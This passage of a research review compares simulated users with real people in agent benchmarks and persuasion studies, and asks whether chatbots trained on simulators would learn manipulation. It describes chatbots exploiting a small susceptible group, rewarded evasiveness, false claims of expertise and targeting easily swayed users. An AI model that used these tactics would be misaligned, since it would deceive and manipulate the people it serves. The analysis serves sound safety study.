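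Two of the comparisons had people play the customer on τ-bench, the customer-service test that Phan and colleagues also used. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people in the United States for 165 airline and retail tasks. Three people did each task with GPT-5.2 as the agent and then filled in a survey. The researchers also ran the tasks with 31 language models as the customer. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used only 18 tasks, all retail, but a wider range of people. They recruited about 40 participants in each of eight groups and 22 in a ninth, from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant did four tasks with GPT-4o as the agent.

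People playing customers may not act like real ones, and in the other two comparisons people had more say over the topic. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 paid workers and nine AI assistants. The workers chose a maths problem to solve or a document to write, and simulated users later did the same tasks. For *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) took about 1,000 conversations on subjects from travel to mental health from public records of chatbot use. They summarised what each person wanted and had seven simulators pursue the same goal.

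### How much easier are simulated users to deal with?

Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements in a *User-Sim Index*, which runs from 0 to 100 and is the plain average of six scores:

- *Communication style*, such as politeness and the length of messages.
- *Information*, meaning how much users reveal and how early.
- *Clarification*, such as expressing doubt, asking what something means or questioning the agent.
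- *Reaction to errors*, such as frustration, accusations and changes of plan.
- *Outcomes*, meaning how closely the agent's success rate matches its success rate with people.
- *Ratings*, meaning how closely the simulator's survey answers match people's.

Each of the first four scores is the average of the scores for several habits. A habit's score is 100 × 2 min(M, H)/(M + H), where M is the simulator's figure and H is the human figure. For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, so politeness scores 100 × 30.6/64.3, or about 48.

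For the outcome score, the researchers sort the tasks into five bands of difficulty. In each band, they take the absolute difference between the agent's success rates with simulated and with real customers. They then average these differences, weighting each band by its number of tasks, to get the *expected calibration error*. An error of 0.12 gives a score of 88. The ratings score works the same way, using the average difference between human and simulated survey answers.

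The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while comparing groups of participants with each other gave 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. For example, GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2.

About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's when it simulated users. When the agent found the wrong flight, one participant twice replied "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised for not knowing the right reservation and told the agent to add three bags to the one it had found.

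The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Phan and colleagues give the same figure for people, so their comparison may rest on the same conversations and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Results also depend on which model plays the customer. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only that model, GPT-4o's success rate on all 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

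Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users to see who caused each failure. They attributed 62% of the failures with people to the user, but only 40% of those with simulated users. People misunderstand instructions or carry out only part of them, whereas a language model told to exchange a keyboard usually requests exactly that.

The evidence that simulated users lack frustration is weaker. Zhou and colleagues counted emotional and accusatory words in all of a user's messages, not just those sent after the agent made a mistake. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini and the human participants used emotional words equally often, in 1.3% of messages.

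In a manipulation study, simulated users who are more cooperative than real people would show too little resistance. In the small model of influence, c is how much an attempt lowers the first rating. With p = 0.5, g = 1 and no forgetting, influence brings a net gain at horizons of six or more turns if c is 2, but at four or more if a more tolerant simulated user lowers c to 1. A study with such users could therefore find manipulation at horizons where it would bring no net gain with real people.

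Cooperative simulated users also stay in the conversation, so we can learn little from these comparisons about how many real users would leave. Zhou and colleagues kept only the conversations that passed an automated quality check, which probably removed some people who had given up. Liu and colleagues made their simulators continue to the fourth turn and stopped them after the tenth. People using a chatbot in their own time can close the window whenever they like. Those departures matter because, in the small model, losing one user in ten was enough to cancel the gain from influence.

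Developers can make simulated users more difficult. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) describes simulated users who are impatient, go off topic, send incomplete messages or ask for services that don't exist. These users give an agent some resistance, but developers still have to decide how often users behave this way.

### Do they give better ratings?

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the survey for the same conversations that people had rated, so differences in the scores can't come from differences in the conversations. GPT-5.1 scored the agent 1.11 points higher than people did on whether it seemed human, a question with three possible answers, and 0.83 points higher on willingness to use it again, on a five-point scale. The paper's abstract describes simulated feedback as uniformly more positive, but GPT-5.1 scored the agent slightly lower than people did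 on whether it had completed the task.

Liu and colleagues looked at feedback that users gave during the conversation, such as praise, criticism or a request to try again. The simulated users gave much more praise than real users. The researchers measured the overall gap with *total variation distance*, roughly the percentage of feedback labels that would have to change for the two groups to match. It was 45 for GPT-4o-mini and about 27 for GPT-5.2, both playing "a human user". It was only 7 for UserLM, a *fine-tuned simulator*, which is a model trained on real users' messages to write as they do.

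A simulated user that rates every conversation too highly does not necessarily change what a chatbot learns. Williams and colleagues reinforced the best-rated sixteenth of conversations, and adding one point to every rating would leave the same conversations at the top. Ratings that are too high for only some kinds of reply can change what it learns. Suppose a booking has failed, and one chatbot says so curtly while another is warm and evasive. If people would rate these replies 6 and 5, a simulated user that adds two points for warmth would rate them 6 and 7, and training would reinforce the evasive reply. GPT-5.1 was generous about manner but not about results, which is consistent with this bias. But this finding comes from averages of its answers, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.1 would rate the evasive reply above the curt one.

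Dou and colleagues tested whether simulations rank assistants in the right order. A separate language model rated each simulated conversation, and the researchers compared its ratings with people's using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. The best set-ups reached 0.77 for tutoring and 0.74 for documents. These are good results for comparing assistants, which is the purpose of *SimulatorArena*.

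These results are less reassuring for training. The researchers adjusted the human ratings for how generously each worker rated overall, so the correlation can't show whether the simulated ratings were too high. They also averaged the ratings within 27 groups, such as one assistant on the hardest maths problems, to smooth out the noise in single conversations. A chatbot in training receives a noisy reward for each conversation, so a feedback model could rank the groups well and still misjudge many of the conversations that training reinforces.

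A developer could not avoid the problem by replacing simulated ratings with an automatic check of whether the agent completed the task, either. Zhou and colleagues' participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's check, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those that passed.

### Would a simulator include a small susceptible group?

Real people often disagree about the same assistant. In Dou and colleagues' study, 34 pairs of workers happened to discuss the same maths problem with the same assistant. The two workers gave different ratings in 85% of these pairs, and their ratings differed by more than one point out of ten in 56%. A simulator that matches the average rating could still miss this variation.

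*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 24 simulators cover the range of real behaviour. Each simulator pursued the same goals as the users in 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. A language model then described how each real and simulated user made requests, responded, gave background and wrote. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 groups by similarity and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each.

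The main measure, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, is zero when two populations behave identically. Two sets of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The closest simulators differed from real users by 0.246 on coding (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 0.411 on writing (UserLM). The simulators missed some things that real users do, and did other things that real users rarely do.

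Most of the simulators also behaved alike, so testing a chatbot with five of them may be little better than testing it with one. Mehri and colleagues matched real users more closely by combining two simulators that behaved differently, which suggests choosing simulators for their differences.

Lack of variety matters for manipulation because the people at risk may be few. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to exploit users who made up only 2% of the total, but the researchers had written those users into the simulation. If a simulator left to itself produces nearly identical users, the result depends on how easily the typical one is swayed. The chatbot may look safe because it never encounters a user it could exploit, or everyone may appear to be at risk because the typical user is easily swayed.

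The usual measures of realism could easily miss a small group of vulnerable users. Suppose a simulator matches real users perfectly except that it leaves out 2% of them. Even if those people fell into groups of their own, the simulator's Jensen–Shannon divergence from real users would be at most about 0.01, which is less than the difference between two sets of real users. The User-Sim Index might not reveal the omission either, because it mostly compares averages. If real users are polite in 15% of their messages, a simulator gets full marks for politeness whether 15% of its users are always polite or all of them are polite 15% of the time. Researchers interested in a vulnerable minority would have to identify those people and compare them separately with their simulated counterparts.

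### Who is simulated worst?

Seshadri and colleagues found that how closely simulated users matched real users depended on who the real users were. The table shows their results for participants aged 18 to 34. The calibration error is in percentage points, and a lower error means the simulated users better predicted how the agent would do with that group.

| Participants aged 18 to 34 | Calibration error | Agent's success rate |
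|---|---|---|
| United States, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| United States, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The differences in success between countries could be due to chance, but the difference between the two American groups is less likely to be. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English (calibration error 11.7) and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English (calibration error 20.3). Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. The researchers recruited only white speakers of Standard American English and only Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

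They also report that simulation made the hardest tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones look too easy. This is partly because of how they defined difficulty. They ran each task five times with a simulated user and classed the tasks that failed all five times as the hardest. The simulated success rate for these tasks was therefore zero by definition, so the rate with real people could not be lower, and in the United States it was 30.8%. A task that really succeeds one time in five would still fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Chance explains less of the error on tasks that succeeded in three of five runs, where the agent succeeded with only 39.0% of American participants, but there were just three such tasks.

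The choice of tasks also affects the comparison between groups. The researchers took three tasks from each of six levels, so the simulated success rate averaged exactly 50%. The simulation will therefore tend to look accurate for any group with whom the agent succeeds about half the time, as it did with speakers of Standard American English.

Even so, a testbed's estimate of harm may not apply equally to everyone. If a simulator writes like a young speaker of Standard American English, a chatbot trained with it may learn cues and tactics that suit that population, and the testbed would not show how other people respond. Nobody has measured whether the people whom simulators imitate worst are more or less open to manipulation than others.

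### Do detailed profiles help?

An obvious remedy is to tell the simulator more about the person it is playing. The results so far disagree.

| Comparison | Closest simulator | What happened with more detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Dou and colleagues | GPT-4o for tutoring, Gemini 2.0 Flash for documents | Rankings of assistants came closer to people's |
| Liu and colleagues | UserLM | Users revealed even more about themselves than before |
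| Zhou and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.1 | The User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 |
| Seshadri and colleagues | Not ranked | Calibration improved for three groups and worsened for two |

Dou and colleagues found the clearest benefit from profiles. With GPT-4o as the simulator, profiles raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. They also cut the simulator's average tutoring message from 90 words to 24, compared with 16 for people. For tutoring, the most useful profiles described only how the person interacts, such as how they ask for clarification and give feedback.

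These profiles came from real people, however. GPT-4o wrote each one after reading the conversation that the simulator would then imitate, which may have unintentionally raised the correlation. If an assistant explained a problem badly, the student's messages would be full of complaints and confusion, the profile would record these habits, and the simulated conversation would probably go badly too. A stricter test would use a profile based on the same person's conversation with a different assistant.

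Liu and colleagues instead had a language model invent profiles to fit the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes who wants advice on managing it. These profiles barely changed how closely the simulated users' feedback matched real users' feedback, and they made the simulated users talk about themselves far too much. The gap in personal disclosure, already large at 58 for both models, rose to 92 for GPT-5.2 and 89 for Gemma 3.

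Simulated users who volunteer their illnesses, relationships and plans may reveal who is vulnerable much earlier than real people would. This could matter a great deal for manipulation, because in the small model, influencing users became worthwhile far sooner when the chatbot could recognise the susceptible ones. A language model also wrote Williams and colleagues' user profiles, and the chatbot could read them directly.

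*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a similar problem with simulated people who discussed the board game Othello with an assistant. They were more likely than real participants to name exact squares. The researchers therefore replayed real participants' messages to the assistant for their causal test. Replaying messages shows how an assistant answers what a person actually wrote, but not what that person would have written next.

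Asking a simulator to be less agreeable has mixed effects too. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and it showed less emotion than before. Seshadri and colleagues asked only for less politeness. Simulated users then became a better guide for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but a worse one for the other two groups.

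Fine-tuned simulators look more promising, but their rankings change from one test to another. UserLM came closest to real users in Liu and colleagues' comparison and on Mehri and colleagues' writing tasks. Both comparisons used conversations from WildChat, a public collection on which UserLM was trained, so its training data may have included some of the real replies it was compared with. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, it scored only 62.0. Another fine-tuned model, HumanLM-opinion, nearly matched the best simulator on coding but came last in customer service, with 46.9. Zhou and colleagues think these small models have trouble following the detailed instructions needed to play a customer. Simulated therapy patients would need their own comparison with real ones.

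Most developers who train assistants with simulated users still use *role-playing simulators*, which are general assistant models prompted to act as a user, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. Williams and colleagues also used them.

### What happens when the chatbot disagrees?

How users react to disagreement is more relevant to manipulation than how politely they return a product. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Xindi Huang (2026) searched WildChat for replies in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a user's claim. Simulators then wrote the user's next message, and a language model judged whether the real and simulated users pushed back. The main comparison used 1,777 conversations, and the Claude models played the user in about 200.

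| User | Pushed back after a challenge | Pushed back after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Four of the five simulators pushed back more than people did, so "too cooperative" doesn't fully describe them. A model can be undemanding and still argue about facts. Luna pushed back equally often whether the assistant had agreed or disagreed with it, and seemed to react to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a claim that another language model judged false, Luna objected 58% of the time and real users 12%. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while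 Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong.

A testbed that uses a simulated user like Luna could make some kinds of manipulation look less rewarding than they are. If a chatbot flattered people by endorsing their false beliefs, the simulated user would object more than half the time, but real users would object only about one time in eight. Simulated users could also object too often to lies that a language model recognises but most people don't. Excess cooperation has the opposite effect, so making every simulated user more stubborn wouldn't correct both errors.

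The size of these differences is uncertain because the challenges and endorsements came from different conversations, language models did all the labelling, and the percentages leave out people who never replied. Real users were slightly more likely to leave after a challenge than after an endorsement, while the simulators rarely left at all. Comparing next messages also doesn't measure resistance to influence, since someone may object and then accept the chatbot's view, or say nothing and remain unconvinced.

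## Do simulated people change their minds as real people do?

Language models playing people change their minds more readily than the people they play, and partly in response to different arguments. Four studies from 2026 support this by comparing how people and models react to the same or similar arguments. The studies concern opinions, such as whether everyone should receive a basic income, and none measured whether changes of mind lasted. They can therefore help designers of simulated users judge how often attempts to influence those users should work, but not how quickly the effects should fade.

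### How people's beliefs move

Most research on persuasion by AI measures a belief once before a conversation and once after it. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) also measured it during the conversation. Participants rated a claim from 0 (no agreement) to 100 (full agreement) and then discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 argued for the claim if the rating was 50 or lower and against it otherwise. After each of its messages, usually four, participants rated the claim again.

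The researchers looked most closely at 84 people who discussed the claim "Social media are making people stupid". A clustering algorithm split them into two groups by the pattern of their ratings. Beliefs moved an average of 4 points in the direction GPT-5 was arguing for in one group (44 people) and 44 points in the other (40 people). Most of the second group's movement came early in the conversation, and their beliefs then moved partly back.

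The researchers set the algorithm to find two groups, so the result doesn't prove that there are two kinds of people. Moore and colleagues say the groups mainly reflect how far people moved. People who agreed strongly at the start were more likely to be in the second group, perhaps because they had more room to move. Someone who started at 90 could fall by 90 points, but someone who started at 40 could move by at most 60. Asking for a rating after every message may also have changed how people responded.

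The average change, about 23 points, is far more than most of the first group moved and far less than most of the second. A simulator in which everyone moved by 23 points would match the average but misrepresent nearly everyone.

### Simulated people are too easy to move

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) matched every simulated person with a real one. They asked 391 people in the UK about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. On each topic, participants rated their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale and read three comments from a debating forum on Reddit. They then rated their agreement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six language models played each participant. The models received the person's first rating, familiarity with the topic,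 demographic details and personality scores, and had to produce the second rating and the ranking.

People often kept their first rating. The models changed theirs more often, but their changes tended to be smaller than those people made. The models also chose the neutral position too often, and most of them chose the extremes too rarely.

For five of the six models, the researchers found no significant tendency to err in one direction. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-5-Mini's final ratings differed from people's by 0.01 points on average, but its typical error for one person was 0.82 points. Even the most accurate model, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, had a typical error of 0.64 points.

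Frequent small shifts and rare large ones can give a chatbot the same average reward, but if it can tell which users are likely to move, the rare large shifts can make manipulation worthwhile in shorter conversations. Suppose that, as in the small model of influence, an attempt lowers the first rating by 2 points. If it raises every user's later ratings by half a point, the chatbot gains overall in conversations of six or more turns. If it instead raises half of the users' later ratings by a full point and doesn't affect the others, the average effect is the same, but a chatbot that targets only the users it can move gains in conversations of four or more turns. A simulator that makes people too similar could therefore hide manipulation that occurs at short horizons and targets the most easily moved users.

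The models' rankings of the comments barely correlated with people's (between −0.04 and 0.02, where 1 means identical rankings). This was a hard test, because the participants disagreed with each other about which comments were convincing, so one participant might not have predicted another's ranking either. But the models favoured much the same comments whichever participant they were playing. A chatbot trained with them could learn one argument that works on nearly every simulated user, although there may be no such argument for real people.

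In tests with three of the models, leaving out participants' demographics, personality or both had no consistent effect on accuracy. Giving the models each person's actual first rating mattered much more. When the models had to predict that rating too, their predictions were too moderate, and all six then erred in a consistent direction on the second rating.

Pohl and colleagues warn that this could cause *simulation drift* in longer simulations. Each round starts from the belief the simulator produced in the previous one, so errors can build up even if the first round started from real data. In a ten-turn conversation, a designer can supply a realistic belief only at the beginning, so the later turns may be the least realistic. The ratings of those later turns determine whether slow influence brings a net gain.

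*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026), a study of social pressure, found a similar readiness to change. The researchers reused an experiment in which people rated statements about immigration or oil and fuel from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). Participants then saw other people's ratings, could revise their own, and chose whom to follow in later rounds. Each of 12 language models played 341 of the participants through three rounds, for a total of 1,023 cases per model.

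To measure conformity, Proma and colleagues calculated how far each person's first rating was from the average of the ratings they saw, and correlated this gap with how much they changed their rating. The correlation was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, reaching 0.55, although three of those differences could be due to chance. The remaining model showed almost no conformity. On average, the models also changed their ratings more than people did.

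The comparison isn't entirely fair, because each model started from its own guess at the participant's first rating. Two-thirds of the statements were false, and the models that reason before answering often began by strongly disagreeing. A model that starts at 0 when its peers average 2 can only move towards them. But this can't explain the whole result, since the other models started closer to people's ratings on average and conformed even more.

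If simulated users conform this easily, a chatbot may be rewarded too much for telling them that everybody else agrees. People were also somewhat more inclined than most of the models to follow those who already shared their views, so a testbed might underestimate how much a chatbot gains with real users by agreeing with them from the start.

### Different arguments work

If simulated users respond to different arguments than real people do, an AI trained on them can learn tactics that don't work on real people and drop ones that do, even if the simulation gets the average amount of persuasion right.

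*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared simulated people with real ones using ChangeMyView, the forum from which Pohl and colleagues took their comments. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and answer a reply that changes their mind with a delta symbol. Chen and colleagues collected 3,016 replies that had earned a delta directly, without further discussion, and paired each with a reply to the same post that had not. They then had eight models play the poster and judge, for each reply separately, whether it had changed their view.

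Half of the replies had succeeded, so guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time. Their agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was between 0.079 and 0.178. A perfect score is unrealistic, because the models had no information about the poster beyond the post, and a poster may be partly persuaded without awarding a delta. But the models agreed more with each other than with people, with kappas of 0.19 to 0.55.

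Two models with similar error rates also tended to respond in opposite ways. The reported errors imply that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies, while Zhipu's GLM-4.7 accepted about 33%. A testbed's simulated users could be gullible or stubborn depending on which model played them.

The researchers also had GPT-5.1 label each reply by Aristotle's three kinds of appeal: logic, emotion and the speaker's credibility. Credibility includes personal experience, expertise and references to authorities. The table shows how often replies changed minds, with model figures averaged over all eight models.

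| The reply appeals to | Share of replies | Changed people's minds | Changed models' minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion only | 1.0% | 41.7% | 24.3% |
| Credibility only | 0.2% | 30.8% | 29.7% |
| Emotion and credibility | At most 1.5% | 42.9% | 49.1% |
| Logic, emotion and credibility | 15.2% | 57.1% | 65.9% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that models respond too weakly to emotion and too strongly to credibility. On these figures, if a chatbot that already appeals to emotion also claimed expertise, its success rate would rise by about 1 percentage point with people and 25 with models. Training on simulated users would therefore strongly reinforce the claim to expertise. It would also discourage purely emotional appeals, which work much better on people than on models.

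The evidence for this is thin, however. One per cent of the replies is only about 60, so the true human success rate for emotional appeals could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 54%. The models' 24% is still below that range. Appeals to credibility alone persuaded people and models about equally often, but this comparison is based on roughly 13 replies. The results for replies that made all three appeals are more reliable because there were many of them, but they can't show which appeal the models overvalued. Length may also have helped these replies persuade, since long replies persuaded both people and models more often, and a reply that makes three kinds of appeal is probably longer than most.

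People's reactions to GPT-5 give some independent support on credibility. In 32 of Moore and colleagues' conversations, people changed their views less when GPT-5 tried harder to establish its own credibility. The researchers found the same pattern in 750 conversations from an earlier experiment on AI persuasion. Their paper gives conflicting accounts of whether participants knew in advance that they were talking to an AI. This could matter a great deal, because few people would trust a chatbot that claimed years of experience as a doctor.

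Emotional appeals had no clear effect in either of those sets of conversations, but among the 84 people who discussed social media, those who heard more of them were more likely to be in the group whose views moved a lot. None of these comparisons assigned the appeals at random, so GPT-5 may have made more emotional appeals to people who were already changing their minds.

Ordinary emotional appeals also differ from emotional manipulation. A forum reply that describes losing a child appeals to emotion, but it doesn't make readers feel guilty for ending the conversation. None of these studies compared how people and models respond to guilt, flattery or threats. A reasonable but unproven worry is that a testbed would exaggerate the danger of false claims to authority, and would miss emotional manipulation because its simulated users are too hard to move emotionally.

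A designer could make simulated users respond more to emotion, as Williams and colleagues did for action-advice, but would need human data to decide how much more.

The studies also found that people and models respond to different features of a reply. On ChangeMyView, replies whose vocabulary differed more from the original post persuaded people more often but models less often. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people respond to new ideas and models to replies that stay on topic. Confident wording made replies more persuasive to people but had no clear effect on models. Saying "we" and "our" made models less likely to change their view but had no clear effect on people. A chatbot trained with simulated users might learn to repeat the user's words and avoid both confident claims and words like "we", which could make it less persuasive to people than it appeared in training.

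### Playing a person or predicting one

Chen and colleagues then prompted the models to act as outside observers and predict whether the reply would change the poster's mind. All eight became more resistant. The share of replies that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted fell from about 80% to about 20%, although the posts and replies were the same. The researchers suspect that a model playing the poster tends to agree with whoever is talking to it, and that this tendency weakens when it describes somebody else.

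The change of role lowered success rates by 24 to 26 percentage points for replies that included logic, but by 14 to 20 points for the rest. Switching from "you are this user" to "predict what this user would do" would therefore change both how resistant the simulated users are and which tactics work best on them.

If a testbed asks the model to play the user in one prompt and to predict the user in another, the simulated person could sound convinced but act unconvinced. When the models predicted the user instead of playing the user, their responses to most features of the text were closer to people's, but all eight rejected far too many of the replies that had actually persuaded people, so neither role is more realistic in every respect.

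### A simulated person with explicit beliefs

Moore and colleagues tried to fix such problems by keeping the simulated person's beliefs outside the language model, in a *Bayesian network*. This is a set of related beliefs with probabilities that specify how each one affects the others. For the claim about social media, one related belief might be that endless feeds shorten people's attention spans. One language model writes the related beliefs in advance, and another estimates the probabilities. The researchers built networks for 27 claims, with about three or four supporting beliefs each.

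When a message arrives, a language model splits it into separate arguments. For each argument, it identifies which belief the argument addresses, how relevant it is, whether it supports or opposes that belief, and how much it relies on logic, emotion and credibility. Ordinary code then updates the probability of each affected belief, and a language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

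The update multiplies the probability of every state of affairs in which the addressed belief is true, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one. For an argument that supports the belief, the multiplier is

1 + (φ/3) × r × u,

where φ is the argument's force for this particular person, r is its relevance from 0 to 1, and u is its direction, which is 1 for full support. For an argument against the belief, the code divides by the corresponding amount instead.

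Suppose a simulated woman thinks there is a 40% chance that feeds shorten attention spans. She gives the claim that social media make people stupid an 80% chance if feeds do this and a 30% chance if they don't. The persuader sends a fully relevant argument, with a force of 0.9, that feeds shorten attention spans. The multiplier is 1 + 0.3 = 1.3.

| Do feeds shorten attention spans? | Do social media make people stupid? | Before | Multiplier | After rescaling |
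|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.32 | 1.3 | 0.371 |
| Yes | No | 0.08 | 1.3 | 0.093 |
| No | Yes | 0.18 | 1 | 0.161 |
| No | No | 0.42 | 1 | 0.375 |

Her belief that social media make people stupid is the sum of the two rows in which they do. It rises from 50% to 53%, although the persuader argued only about attention spans. Three more equally strong arguments would raise it to 63%.

The researchers compared this simulated person with two simpler ones. One was a language model given only the claim, its starting belief and the conversation. The other was also given the related beliefs in its prompt, but no code updated them.

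| Test | Belief network | Model told the related beliefs | Model without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, out of 100 (people scored 80.0) | 81.3 | 64.2 | 64.7 |
| Error in predicting real people (using another person: 0.151) | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| Difference between arguing for and against a claim | 0.077 | 0.236 | 0.154 |
| Extra movement when the persuader only repeats the claim | −0.069 | +0.098 | +0.076 |

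The high human-likeness scores come from another language model, GPT-5.4, which read each conversation with its belief ratings and judged how human the simulated person seemed. It may give high scores to a plausible pattern of small changes even if no particular person would have changed that way.

The second test measures accuracy directly, by starting each simulator from a real participant's beliefs and comparing the results with those of a real person who started from similar beliefs. The advantage almost disappears on this test. All three simulators had a smaller error than another real person, but this doesn't show that they behave more realistically than people do, because guessing the average can also produce a smaller error. If three people move by 0, 20 and 40 points, guessing 20 for everyone misses by 13 points on average, while using one of them to predict another misses by 27.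 Moore and colleagues treat this test, which used a single claim, as a pilot.

The last two tests support the belief network more strongly. In the last one, a persuader only stated in every message that the claim was true, or that it was false. This moved both simpler simulators more than GPT-5's actual arguments did. In one conversation about internet censorship, the repeated sentence moved a simulated belief from 3% to 92%, while GPT-5 left it at 3%. When the researchers ranked this crude persuader against five leading language models, it came first with one of the simpler simulators and second with the other, but last with the belief network. A chatbot trained on either simpler simulator could learn to repeat a claim instead of arguing for it.

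The network resists repetition largely because of how the researchers built it. A bare assertion contains little logic, emotion or credibility, so it has almost no force. The researchers also set each simulated person's tastes by hand, so that one type responds only to logic, another only to emotion and a third only to credibility. The third type is hard to reconcile with their finding that people's views shifted less when GPT-5 stressed its credibility. Because the researchers chose which tactics would work on each type, we can't use the network to learn which tactics work on real people.

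The update rule also matters for studies of longer horizons. Because the rule multiplies, the order of messages doesn't change the result, so early messages can't make later ones more effective within the network. A chatbot would gain nothing there by spending three turns winning someone's trust before making its claim. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they left out trust between the two sides. And since only a new argument changes a belief, the simulated person doesn't drift back the way many participants did. In the small model's terms, forgetting is zero, so any successful influence benefits the chatbot for the rest of the conversation.

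Because the rule is in code, however, a designer can add forgetting or trust to it and check each change against people's turn-by-turn ratings.

### Changing what someone wants

The four studies measure agreement with statements, but in theory the most worrying kind of influence is a lasting change in what a person wants, like Bob's taste for conspiracy theories. A chatbot could change either a person's beliefs or their desires without changing the other. For example, it could make someone want to smoke even though they still believe that smoking is deadly.

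One part of Moore and colleagues' experiment comes closer. They had 106 people name a real decision they were facing, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one, and GPT-5 argued for or against it. These people's views moved significantly further than those of a comparison group of nine, who discussed something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats. But agreeing more with "I should leave my job" at the end of a ten-minute conversation doesn't show that someone will want a different life a month later.

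*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI assistants notice that a user's preferences have changed. To make the preferences of its simulated users change about as often as real people's do, the researchers followed 160 people for 13 weeks. In seven surveys, the participants rated 52 everyday preferences, ranging from food and daily routine to risk and planning. They also described a new experience they were planning for the next two weeks, named six preferences it might affect, and rated those six before the event and again in the next survey. The full dataset contains 83,024 ratings.

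Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. This happened after 17.5% of 470 events, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. The ratings that met the three-point cutoff moved by 3.64 points on average, though the cutoff meant this average couldn't be below three. In the benchmark, the researchers gave each life event a 15% chance of changing a simulated user's preferences.

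These figures probably overstate how often new experiences change what people want. Participants had picked the six preferences because they thought the event might affect them. The 17.5% also includes changes that would have happened without any event, because people's moods vary and they don't use a scale the same way every time. Participants rated all 52 preferences every time, so their ratings of the other preferences could help to estimate these changes.

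For manipulation research, the data are most useful as the baseline that Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence requires. If many people's tastes shift noticeably in an ordinary two weeks, a simulated user whose preferences change during a month of conversations has not necessarily been manipulated. A realistic testbed would include these ordinary changes and count only the additional changes the chatbot caused.

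The data contain nothing about that addition, because no AI tried to change the participants' preferences. In the benchmark, too, only life events change what simulated users want, and the assistant's messages do not. A chatbot trained with these users could therefore never increase its reward by changing their preferences, so they would be a useful control group in a search for preference shifts.

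*HorizonBench* also gives designers a reason to store preferences explicitly, as Moore and colleagues do with beliefs. In each question, a model reads a history in which a life event may have changed what the user wants, then chooses the reply that suits the user's current preference. The best of 25 models got 52.8% right, and all of them did worse when the preference had changed. The researchers kept only difficult questions, so these scores are weak evidence about ordinary conversations. But even when two of the newest models saw only the relevant conversations, adding one sentence that stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 percentage points. A feedback model that has to infer a changed preference from the conversation might also keep rating replies by what the user used to want, so the training would not register the change.

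Storing the preference would solve that problem, but the designer would still have to decide how much each of the chatbot's messages changes it. The belief studies give a rough idea of how often an argument changes people's minds within minutes, and *HorizonBench* gives a rough idea of how much people's preferences change over weeks for other reasons. Neither gives a figure for how much weeks of conversation with a chatbot would change a person's preferences.

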